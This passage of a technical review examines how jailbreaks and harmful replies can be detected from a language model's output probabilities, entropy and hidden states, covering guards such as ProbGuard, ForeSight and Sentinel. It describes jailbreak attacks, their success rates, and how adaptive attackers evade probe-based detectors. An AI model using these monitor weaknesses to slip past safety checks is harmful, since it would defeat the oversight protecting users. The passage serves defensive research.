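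The loss also depends strongly on the warning's wording. Zhao and colleagues measured the lowest loss during each of Qwen's replies to AutoDAN jailbreaks, using the untrained model.

| Ending of the warning | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| illegal and unethical | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| against the law | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| unethical and dangerous | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| not allowed and harmful | 4.39 | 4.41 |

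With the cutoff at 2.0, "illegal and unethical" would flag most of these replies, "against the law" would miss more than half, and "not allowed and harmful" would miss over 90%. The replies are equally harmful in each case, so the loss depends on how common the phrase is as well as how well it suits the content. A cutoff chosen for one phrase therefore can't be used for another. Taking the difference between this loss and the loss on a matching phrase such as "legal and ethical", measured at the same point, might remove some of this effect, much as the refusal margin removes movement shared by its two lists.

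Zhao and colleagues interpret low losses as a sign that the model remains aware of the harm but suppresses that awareness to continue fluently. The losses may instead be low because writers often call identity theft illegal, which should make the warning likely after a guide to identity theft even if the model has only learnt to continue text. The inserted words also change the model's input. A low loss shows that the model can connect the passage with illegality when prompted. That is enough for a detector, but it doesn't show whether the connection played any part in writing the passage.

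### Entropy by kind of word

Hand-named groups can also help to locate the model's uncertainty within a reply. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step:

H = −Σ p × ln p, over all tokens in the vocabulary.

The entropy is 0.33 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.39 if four tokens have probabilities of 0.25 each. The average entropy over a reply was lower when models responded safely to jailbreaks than when they produced harmful content.

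| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Shen and colleagues then sorted the tokens into three groups. Entropy was lowest for words that acknowledge a risk, higher for general words, and highest for words that signal willingness to help. They argue that safety training teaches a model a small number of refusals until it predicts each word with near certainty, while a jailbreak puts it in an unfamiliar situation. They conclude that models have an internal sense of when they should refuse.

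They also used low entropy as a training reward, with 15,000 prompts and no harm labels. The share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. The reward would have this effect if the most predictable of several replies to such prompts was usually a refusal, whatever made it predictable.

Variety of wording could account for much of the difference in entropy between refusal and compliance words. There are only a few common ways to decline a request, but a helpful answer can open with "Sure", "Certainly", "Here's" or the answer itself, and then continue in many directions, whether the request is for a cake recipe or a lottery scam. If compliance words have equally high entropy in replies to ordinary requests, their high entropy in harmful replies reflects the many possible ways to answer and isn't evidence that the harm made the model less certain.

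## Forecasting harm from the first ten tokens

ProbGuard, a guard model from August 2026, uses the protected model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply, typically ten, to predict the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe. A refusal margin or an entropy describes the model's state at one step, so an operator still has to work out what that state means for the rest of the reply.

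### Risk as a share of continuations

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define the risk after k tokens as

C = P(J(R) = 1 | x, S),

where x is the prompt, S is the state of the reply after k tokens, R is the finished reply, and J is a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. An unfinished reply often has no correct label yet, but it does have a risk, which is the total probability of its unsafe continuations.

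Nobody can list all the continuations, so Huang and colleagues let the protected model finish the reply N = 16 times, with up to 512 tokens each time, and take the share that the judge calls unsafe:

target = (1/N) × Σ J(R), over the N finished replies.

If 6 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.375. With so few samples, chance has a large effect. The standard error of the share is

√(C × (1 − C) / N),

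which is √(0.25 / 16) = 0.125 when the true risk is 0.5. About a fifth of the time, such a prefix (the part of the reply written so far) will get a target below 0.375 or above 0.625. When the true risk is 0.02, the standard error is only 0.035.

Huang and colleagues compared risk estimates from 16 samples with estimates from 128, using Qwen3-8B on prompts from PKU, a safety dataset. The two estimates fell on different sides of the threshold between safe and unsafe for 3.6% of prefixes. Their root-mean-square difference was 0.071. This is less than 0.125, the standard error of a 16-sample estimate when the risk is 0.5, because most prefixes had a risk near 0 or 1.

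Sampling noise has a limited effect on training, because errors on thousands of prefixes tend to cancel out, but it does limit the best possible test result. The square of 0.071 is about 0.005, so even a guard that predicted the exact risk of every prefix would have a Brier score of roughly 0.005 against targets based on 16 samples.

The risk also depends on how the protected model picks its tokens. Huang and colleagues sampled the continuations at temperature 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A service that always picks the most likely token has only one possible continuation, so its true risk is either 0 or 1.

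### Errors by the judge

ProbGuard's judge has to be accurate, because taking more samples doesn't help if the judge mislabels them. It also has to be fast. If each of the 3,000 training prompts supplied a prefix of every length from 5 to 15 tokens, one protected model would need 528,000 finished replies. At the speeds in the paper, GPT-5 would take 13 days to label them. Huang and colleagues trained a judge, CalibEval, that would take about 43 minutes. According to its model card, CalibEval is a version of RoBERTa-large, a text classifier much smaller than a chat model, and by default it labels a reply unsafe when its probability for that label is at least 0.5.

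On PKU replies, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of those that the dataset labels unsafe and 5.8% of those that it labels safe. A formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, gives the effect of such errors on a measured share:

expected share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity (the true positive rate) is 0.944, and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) is 0.942. The expected target is therefore 0.886 × C + 0.058. The average target is 0.058 for a prefix that never leads to harm (C = 0) and 0.944 for one that always does (C = 1). When C is near 0.5, the two kinds of error cancel. An operator could reverse the formula to convert a score of 0.30 into a risk of 0.27.

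That correction assumes the same error rates everywhere, which is unlikely. The 16 continuations of one prefix often resemble each other, so a judge that misclassifies one will probably misclassify several. Jailbreaks also make judging harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four widely used judge models with human labels on replies to five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These were hard cases, because another automatic judge had already marked every reply as harmful. The paper did not test CalibEval, but CalibEval's 5.8% error rate on PKU may be a poor estimate of its error rate on replies from attacked models.

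ProbGuard's own tests can't reveal this problem, because CalibEval also labels the continuations used for testing. If CalibEval labels a certain style of refusal as compliance, ProbGuard scores better by reproducing that error.

### From fifty probabilities to one vector

ProbGuard is a language model, built on Qwen3-8B in its main version, and it has to work with protected models that split text into different tokens. A language model normally converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers learnt for that token. ProbGuard takes an average of embeddings instead.

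For each position in the reply, Huang and colleagues keep the 50 largest probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1:

p̄(j) = p(j) / Σ p, over the 50 tokens.

They turn each of these tokens back into text and split it into ProbGuard's own tokens. If there are several pieces, they average the embeddings:

e(j) = (1/q) × Σ E(u), over the q pieces u,

where E(u) is ProbGuard's embedding of a piece. The vector for the position is then

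z = Σ p̄(j) × e(j).

In the toy model from the first section, the two most likely first tokens on the harmful request were "Sure" at 0.660 and "Sorry" at 0.243. Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. If ProbGuard's embeddings were (2, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 2) for "Sorry", their weighted average would be (1.46, 0.54). Ten positions give ten such vectors, which ProbGuard processes along with the prompt as if they were ten words.

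Training then adjusts ProbGuard to minimise

loss = −[target × ln Ĉ + (1 − target) × ln(1 − Ĉ)],

where Ĉ is its predicted risk. With a target of 0.375, the loss is 0.66 for a prediction of 0.375 and 1.48 for a prediction of 0.9. This is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary guards use, except that the target can be a fraction.

The vectors don't record which token the model wrote. If the model samples "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.24, the vector for that position still puts most of its weight on "Sure", and ProbGuard can detect the choice only from the probabilities at the next position. The example code on *ProbGuard*'s model card avoids this problem by always choosing the most likely token. It also keeps 20 probabilities per position, while the paper uses 50. The card lists the method of choosing tokens as a factor that affects the results, so an operator whose service samples its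 replies should test ProbGuard with sampling.

### Nine settings and six attacks

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on replies from three protected models to 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. The table compares its forecasts after ten tokens with those of the best of 13 other methods in each column. Both measures score forecasts against the share of continuations that are unsafe, and lower is better.

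| Protected model | Prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best other | Calibration error, ProbGuard | Calibration error, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 0.0249 | 0.0979 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.1172 | 0.0259 | 0.0999 |
| Qwen3-8B | SEval | 0.0563 | 0.2112 | 0.0539 | 0.1187 |
| Llama 3 8B | PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 | 0.0275 | 0.1075 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0838 | 0.0466 | 0.1238 |
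| Llama 3 8B | SEval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 | 0.0989 | 0.0942 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0088 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0391 | 0.0130 | 0.0290 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SEval | 0.0272 | 0.0697 | 0.0347 | 0.0600 |

The paper's method has the best Brier score in all nine settings, which supports the summary's claim of the best calibration throughout. On Llama 3 with SEval, however, ShieldHead (a classifier attached to the protected model's last hidden state) has a slightly lower calibration error.

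Most of the competing methods measure something other than whether a reply will become unsafe. The strongest on average is Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's guard. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predict, Don't React* that it is trained to find the first token at which a reply has already become unsafe. Ten tokens into most replies, nothing unsafe has appeared yet, so a "safe" label can be correct by that standard and still be a poor forecast. A guard that judges the prompt makes the opposite mistake by assigning a high risk to requests that the model is about to refuse.

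Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B. They ran six kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests and let each defence act after ten tokens. Without a defence, 45.8% of the attacks succeeded. With ProbGuard, 9 out of 1,200 succeeded (0.75%), and with Llama Guard 3, 29 did (2.4%). On the half of the requests that came from HarmBench, YuFeng-XGuard and ProbGuard had the same average attack success rate, 0.67%.

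These rates show only the benefit of stopping replies. A guard that stopped every reply would let no attacks through, and Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. ProbGuard's training prompts were also all harmful, so it has learnt to distinguish harmful requests the model will answer from those it will refuse. An ordinary question about cooking belongs to neither group. An operator would need to measure false alarms on normal traffic before using the reported threshold, which Huang and colleagues chose on PKU prompts.

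GPT-5 judged which attacks had succeeded. In the comparison with CalibEval, it rated as unsafe 41.4% of the PKU replies that people had labelled safe, perhaps because it applies a stricter policy than they did. The true success rates, with and without a defence, may therefore be lower than reported.

### What the distribution adds

ProbGuard differs from earlier guards in both its input and its training targets. To separate the effects of these differences, Huang and colleagues trained another version on the same targets but gave it the reply's tokens without the probabilities. The table shows Brier scores on PKU.

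| Protected model | Best other method | Tokens, same target | Probabilities, same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1151 | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0881 | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0101 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

The version without probabilities achieves 98% of the improvement over the best other method on Qwen3-8B, 91% on Llama 3, and 79% on Gemma 2, so most of the gain seems to come from training on the right target. Adding the probabilities reduces the remaining error by 11% on Qwen3-8B and by a little over 20% on the other two models. However, calibration error is lower without them on Qwen3-8B (0.0179 against 0.0249) and on Gemma 2 (0.0058 against 0.0070).

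A third version, which uses hidden states, had a much worse Brier score of 0.0886 on Qwen3-8B, probably because Huang and colleagues used a simple probe for the hidden states and a whole language model for the probabilities. The hidden states can't contain less information than the probabilities, since the model calculates the probabilities from the last hidden state.

Kavumba and colleagues had already shown in April 2026 that a guard can learn to predict this target without using output probabilities. Their guard, StreamGuard, reads plain text and learns to predict the average score a judge would give 16 continuations. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 4.9% of 813 unsafe replies, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It flagged 4.5% of harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%.

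StreamGuard's continuations come from four models, which need not include the model it protects. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B to write the continuations, the guard caught 93.8% of the unsafe replies by the end of the marked unsafe passage, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. If the model writing the continuations often refuses partway through, the same opening will look safer. So StreamGuard's score reflects what a mixture of models would write next. ProbGuard's training targets are based on the model that wrote the opening, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

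The method of combining the 16 scores also affects the results. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the highest score instead of the average, StreamGuard caught 95.1% of unsafe replies in time but flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones. Training on the lowest score reduced these figures to 82.5% and 4.1%. The average falls between the two and is the only one of the three that estimates a probability.

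ProbGuard also reads the prompt, and the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 showed how well a guard can do by judging the prompt alone. Training a version of ProbGuard on the same targets without any of the reply would show how much the reply adds, but Huang and colleagues report no such test. Reading twenty tokens of the reply instead of five lowers the largest ProbGuard's Brier score only from 0.0174 to 0.0157, so most of the useful evidence is in either the first five tokens or the prompt.

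The comparison across protected models suggests that ProbGuard does use the reply. All three models answered the same test prompts, and Gemma 2 probably gave far fewer unsafe answers than Qwen3-8B. One sign is that Qwen3Guard-Stream, which should label most ten-token openings safe, had a Brier score of 0.0101 on Gemma 2 and 0.1151 on Qwen3-8B. A guard that read only the prompt would predict the same risk for both models, so it could not match both sets of targets. ProbGuard's predictions were close to both. It might detect a refusal in the opening, or it might identify the model from its style and use a learned refusal rate for that model.

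Research on soft thinking gives another reason to expect only a small benefit from the probabilities. In soft thinking, a reasoning model receives a probability-weighted average of token embeddings at each step instead of the embedding of one token. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B such averages, and its next predictions were almost the same as when it received only the most likely token. With an artificial mixture of 60% one token and 40% another, the second token's influence faded after the first few layers.

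Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, replaced single averages with the top token's embedding and compared the resulting hidden states. On QwQ-32B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.996, partly because the averages contained little besides the top token. Their mean entropy was 0.18, equivalent to two tokens with probabilities of about 0.955 and 0.045. Unlike QwQ-32B, ProbGuard was trained on averaged embeddings, so it may have learnt to use the less likely tokens. The modest gains on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would fit that.

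### Reading the score and the category

Averaging makes the input hard to interpret. Suppose the embedding of "Well" were (1, 1) in the toy example. An even split between "Sure" and "Sorry" also averages to (1, 1), so the same vector could mean that the model is certain to output "Well" or that it is equally likely to start complying or refusing. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, which makes exact coincidences much less likely, but no single number in the vector corresponds to a particular word.

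An operator can save the original list of 50 tokens and show it to a reviewer, but the list would describe what the protected model was likely to write without explaining ProbGuard's score. An engineer can trace MULI's score or TLO's refusal margin back to named words, but ProbGuard passes the averages through a model with billions of parameters, where the effect of "Sorry" at one position may depend on the prompt and the other positions. Someone could remove "Sorry" from the list, recalculate the average and see how the risk changes, but the result would apply only to that reply.

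The released model also returns a category with its risk score. The model card for *ProbGuard* lists ten hazard categories (Toxicity, Hate, Violence, Sexual, Harm, Drugs, Conflict, Illegal, Medical and Extremism) and None. The category may not explain the score, because it comes from a separate output layer, stored beside the one that produces the risk. The card does not describe how the developers trained or tested this layer, and the training loss in the paper covers only the risk.

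The category is therefore a second prediction from the same input. "Risk 0.8, Drugs" doesn't mean that 80% of the continuations involve drugs, or that drugs caused the high score. The category layer may have learnt to name the topic of the prompt. Some categories also overlap. For example, a violent threat could count as Toxicity, Violence, Harm or Illegal. In the tests in *TRACE*, guards that put much more emphasis on categories often assigned the wrong one, so an operator should check these labels by hand before using them to route cases to reviewers.

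### A forecast from hidden states after one token

ForeSight, from September 2026, forecasts harm after a single token. Unlike ProbGuard, it reads hidden states at many layers and doesn't use the output probabilities, so it can't work with services that return only text or top-k probabilities.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first trains a linear classifier on each layer's hidden state, with a lasso penalty like MULI's. It keeps the numbers with the largest weights, up to 35% of the total weight. It then groups numbers that tend to rise and fall together across the training prompts, and replaces each group with its average. It gives more influence to layers whose classifiers did better in validation. Finally, a small neural network turns the result into a probability of harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces 92,160 numbers per prompt to 648.

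ForeSight's training target is also different. The protected model writes one full reply to each prompt, three judge models label it, and Wang and colleagues keep only the replies on which all three agree. One reply is weak evidence of how risky its opening is, but a classifier trained on many replies can still learn how often similar openings lead to harm. Dropping the disputed replies interferes with this. On HarmEval, one of the five test collections, it removed 122 of Llama's 550 replies, so the scores leave out borderline cases. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not how well the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of harm.

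They also compared ForeSight with MULI, which they retrained to predict harmful replies. On HarmEval with Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight classified 79.1% of replies correctly and MULI 53.5%. Labelling every reply harmless would have been right about 60% of the time, so MULI's regression had learnt nothing useful on this test. The first token's logits may carry only a weak signal, but the problem could equally be that MULI fitted a weight for every token in a large vocabulary to a few hundred examples. ForeSight also had the advantage of using the model's state after the first token, while MULI uses the scores the model computes to pick that token.

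The gap is even larger on Qwen3-8B, where ForeSight's F1 on HarmEval was 83.1 and MULI's was 40.1, but the test set seems to have had only one harmful reply, which is far too few to compare how well the two methods detect harm. Only 9 of the 467 replies that the judges agreed on were harmful. The reported scores match a test set of 94 replies in which ForeSight caught the one harmful reply and raised one false alarm, while MULI missed it and raised 30.

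ForeSight also loses much of its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on the other four, its average F1 on Llama ranged from 41.9 to 59.3. It still beat the retrained MULI every time. Some of its false positives came from alarming prompts that the model answered safely, which suggests that ForeSight's score partly reflects the request, as HaloGuard's did.

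Wang and colleagues also moved the hidden state away from the direction that ForeSight associates with harm, which lowered the share of harmful replies from 79.3% to 70.0%. A random change to the hidden state lowered the share to 74.4%, so about half of the reduction may be unrelated to that direction.

The comparison between layers is more relevant to the limits of output probabilities, which the model calculates from its last layer. A probe on only that layer had an average F1 of 60.9 across the five collections on Llama, while ForeSight, which combines many layers, reached 73.1. Earlier layers therefore seem to hold information about the coming reply that a simple probe can't recover from the last one.

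## What the output layer shows and what earlier layers hold

ForeSight did better using many layers than a probe did using only the last one. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that leading guard models rely on the last layer and overlook useful features in earlier ones. The output layer itself loses little information, because a full set of logits holds nearly everything in the last hidden state. Most of the loss happens before that state, inside the model, or after the output layer, when a service or method keeps only a few of the probabilities.

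### Why a sum of logits is a linear probe

The output layer calculates z = Wh, where h is the last hidden state, W is the grid with one row per token, and z is the list of logits. A detector that gives each token a weight and adds up the weighted logits therefore calculates

score = wᵀz = wᵀWh = (Wᵀw)ᵀh,

where w is the list of token weights. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the hidden state. Its weights, Wᵀw, come from multiplying each token's row by that token's weight and adding up the results.

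In a three-token example from the toy model, the compliance list is "Sure" and "Here", and the refusal list is "Sorry". The refusal margin is the mean of the logits for "Sure" and "Here" minus the logit for "Sorry".

| Token | Row of W | Weight | Weight × row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Here | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Sorry | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Sum | | | (2.5, −0.5) |

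The harmless request had the hidden state (1, 2) and logits of 3, 2 and 1. Its margin is 1.5 whether calculated from the logits (2.5 − 1) or from the probe (2.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2). For the harmful request, with the hidden state (0.5, 2.5), both calculations give 0.

The detectors in earlier sections differ slightly from this formula. TLO, the word-list method of Park and colleagues, picks the ten highest logits from each list at every step, so its probe weights change during the reply. MULI uses log-odds, which for an unlikely token are almost exactly its logit minus a term shared by all tokens. MULI's score is therefore close to a linear probe plus a multiple of that term.

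The formula gives another reason to distrust word weights as explanations, because different weights can produce the same probe. In the toy model, the row for "Sure" is the sum of the rows for "Here" and "Sorry", so its logit is always the sum of theirs. Weights of −0.5 on "Sure", 1.5 on "Here" and 0 on "Sorry" therefore give the same probe as the margin, (2.5, −0.5). These weights leave out "Sorry" and count "Sure" as evidence against compliance, yet they give every possible request the same score as the margin does.

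Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so the token weights can change in at least 27,904 independent ways without changing the weighted sum of the logits. This is probably one reason MULI's weight for "Sorry" varied so much from one training set to another.

### Working back from probabilities to the hidden state

Probabilities determine the logits up to a constant shift, and the differences between logits are usually enough to recover the hidden state. On the harmful request, "Sure" had a probability of 0.660, "Sorry" 0.243 and "Here" 0.089. The logits of "Sure" and "Sorry" differ by log(0.660 / 0.243) = 1.0. The rows for these two words differ by (2, 0), so twice the first number in the hidden state is 1.0, and the first number is 0.5. The logits of "Sure" and "Here" differ by log(0.660 / 0.089) = 2.0, and their rows differ by (−1, 1),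 so the second number is 2.0 more than the first, or 2.5.

Recovering a hidden state of two numbers takes at least three probabilities, and recovering one of 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,097. A full vocabulary easily supplies that many, if the service reports them precisely enough. Many models also rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before the output layer, and the probabilities don't contain its original size. Apart from that size, a classifier with the full logits has the same information as one with the last hidden state, so any difference in their performance comes from their design and training. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct a prompt from the next-token distribution that follows it, sometimes word for word, so the full distribution contains a great deal of information about the prompt's topic.

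### What commercial services return

Few outside users get the full distribution. According to the companies' 2025 documentation, OpenAI and Google returned at most 20 log-probabilities per position, and only for some models, while Anthropic's interface returned none. These limits may have changed since. Anyone who runs an open model can get the full distribution.

Twenty log-probabilities give 19 differences between logits, and so 19 equations for thousands of unknown numbers. This is enough to read "Yes" and "No" from a guard, or to follow a common refusal opening such as "I". It's too few to calculate a refusal margin, since most of the words the margin uses will be outside the top 20. An operator knows only that the probability of each missing token is no higher than the 20th. If the 20th is 0.0001, a missing "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.00009 or of one in a trillion, a difference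 of about 18 in its logit. If the margin uses an average of ten logits, that one token could move it by 1.8. Under DeepInception, Llama-3.1-8B's average margins on harmful and harmless requests differed by only 0.83.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* gives a practical example. Its experiments include SafeDecoding, an older defence that combines the next-token probabilities of the protected model and a safety-trained model, and needs five tokens that are likely under both. In a pilot run using the 20 most likely tokens from each model, the two lists shared fewer than five tokens on 21% of the steps.

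### Identical forecasts, different situations

Even a complete next-token distribution can leave out information needed to predict later tokens. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small models on sequences with known rules. One rule produces digits in groups of three. The first two are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A perfect predictor gives the same probabilities for the second digit whether the first was 0 or 1, but it must still keep track of the first digit because the third depends on it.

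Shai and colleagues could read such distinctions from all the layers together, but the last layer alone did not preserve them well. This makes sense because attention heads processing a later token can use what earlier layers computed for previous tokens, while the last layer's hidden state goes only to the output layer. Training therefore gives the model little reason to keep anything in that last hidden state that it doesn't need to predict the next token.

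A half-written chatbot reply could have much the same next-token probabilities whether it is leading to a recipe or a textbook overview. In a real model, the two distributions would seldom match exactly, but they might differ only in probabilities too small to appear in a top-20 list.

### When refusal words appear

The logit lens applies the output layer to an earlier layer's hidden state, which shows the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses it on 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. Each refusal opens with "I'm sorry, but I" and continues with "cannot", "can't" or "don't".

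| Layer | "sorry" ranked first | "cannot", "can" or "don" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Last | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

The model always wrote its most likely token, so the last row should read 17 in both columns. The two exceptions are probably near ties between tokens that switched order when the researchers ran the text through the model again.

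These counts show the layers where a refusal becomes particular words, but not where the refusal is determined, which could be much earlier. Also, by the time "sorry" appears in the lens's output, the model has already written "I'm", which makes an apology more likely.

Late layers also affect how a refusal is worded. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports removing one refusal-related direction from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B at layer 31 of 42. Some refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A count of first-person refusal words would have fallen even though the model still objected to the request.

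In a reasoning model, the late layers can show almost no sign of a coming refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that "Okay" and "Alright" became the most probable tokens in those layers while "I" and "Sorry" dropped, whether the model went on to comply or eventually refused. In one reading of the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, which left almost nothing for "I".

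### Signals that fade before the output

The logit lens can also measure uncertainty at each depth. *What Intermediate Layers Know* takes the entropy at every token of a prompt, at eight layers, and uses Kendall's tau to measure whether it tends to rise or fall. This statistic compares every pair of positions:

tau = (pairs where entropy rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs.

If five successive tokens have entropies of 3.0, 2.6, 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, entropy rises in one of the ten pairs and falls in the other nine, so tau is −0.8. On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen and rise in Gemma. The table shows the AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts. The last column uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests instead of ordinary harmless ones.

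| Model | About 69% of the way through | Last layer | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.796 | 0.458 | 0.320 |

The signal weakens at the last layer in all three models, though only slightly in Qwen. With the look-alikes, every AUC is below 0.5, which means the harmless prompts usually looked more harmful than the harmful ones. The trend seems to follow the form of a prompt more than its intent. It can't depend entirely on refusal training, since the Llama and Gemma models are base models. The paper describes the method as jailbreak detection, but its tests use collections of harmful requests and don't check whether a prompt produces a harmful reply.

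The best depth also depends on what someone measures. Average entropy, without any trend, separated the prompts best at the last layer.

Much of a harmful prompt's topic can be read from the model's first layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a linear readout, trained on 10,583 harmful prompts, that predicts ten harm categories from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the end of the prompt. On 982 new prompts, its average AUC at layer 22 was 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. Shuffling the training labels reduced the average to 0.497, about the same as guessing. But the AUC was already 0.903 at the first layer, where a model has done little more than combine nearby words, so the prompt's vocabulary probably accounts for most of the readout's success. An AUC of 0.937 doesn't mean that the readout names the right category 94% of the time.

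### Harm in the hidden states, compliance in the reply

Sentinel, a detector from 2026, places a probe on each layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, then combines five to eight layers whose probes make different mistakes. Liu, He and colleagues used it in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* to study prompts disguised by role play and similar framing. The disguises reduced refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. Information that separates harmful from harmless prompts is still present, but the model often answers anyway. Liu and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and enforcement.

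"Recognition" may be too strong a word, because the probes seem to rely partly on vocabulary. Their harmful training examples were 1,000 descriptions derived from sexually explicit images, and their harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. On Qwen3-4B, the probes already worked well after the first layer, which also suggests that they rely partly on vocabulary. Sentinel classified over 90% of prompts correctly on average for each of six models, but its AUC was only between 0.60 and 0.78 on the test set with the most varied sources. Liu and colleagues state that their probes show which prompts are separable, not which features the model uses to write its reply.

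Liu and colleagues also compared the hidden states for each disguised prompt with those for the original prompt, which the model had refused. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 through the middle layers and fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. They interpret this drop as the point where the model overrides its refusal. But late layers prepare the next word, so two prompts that lead to different openings should differ most there, even if the cause lies in an earlier layer.

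A much larger model shows a similar fall. In a forum post about the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Hoffend (2025) reports that on jailbreaks, a measure of harm dropped by 51% between its peak and the output, compared with 6 to 13% on plain harmful requests. Hoffend notes that other explanations are possible.

Combining layers makes Sentinel harder to defeat, whatever the probes detect. Attackers who knew every detail of a single-layer version defeated it every time, after about 13 steps of automatic search. Against the full version, they succeeded at most 58% of the time, because changes that evaded detection at some layers made detection at others more likely.

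### What happens when a model skips a layer

Changing later layers can show whether they matter to the outcome, which a probe can't do. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studies models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 8.3% of a set of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth, a version that skips layers.

The loss of safety was not simply a failure to represent harm. A linear probe on layer 16 of 32 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe still classified them as harmful at layer 20.

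Li and Harris then changed one later layer at a time while the model read the prompt. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into compliance. Skipping layer 21, for example, changed "I cannot provide a fake news report" to "Here is a fake news report". In one case, restoring a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change, so a single late layer rarely decides the outcome.

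Much of the effect occurred before the reply began. When Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt, the share of harmful answers fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. When they restored them only while it wrote the reply, the share fell to 36.4%. But restoring them for the prompt also raised refusals of harmless prompts on another test from 12.0% to 27.6%.

Li and Harris also copied the layer-16 hidden state at the last token of a request about how attackers exploit authentication flaws into a request about how developers repair them. The reply to the second request then began "I am not capable of providing tutorials" but went on to outline how developers can make repairs. A random state of the same size did not produce this opening. This is only one pair of requests, but the result fits other evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately. An operator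 who read only the first-token probabilities would have expected a refusal and missed that the task was still harmless.

### Evidence at the wrong position

Most of the probes above read only the last token position of the prompt, which is also where MULI's logits come from. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tests what this choice misses by applying probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts to harmful requests, first alone and then inside jailbreak templates. The table compares these probes with a method that uses the hidden states at all of the user's tokens.

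| Model | Plain requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Jailbreaks caught, all tokens | Look-alikes flagged, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

A larger probe did not solve the problem. Increasing its internal width from 64 numbers to 1,024 raised the share of jailbreaks caught to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

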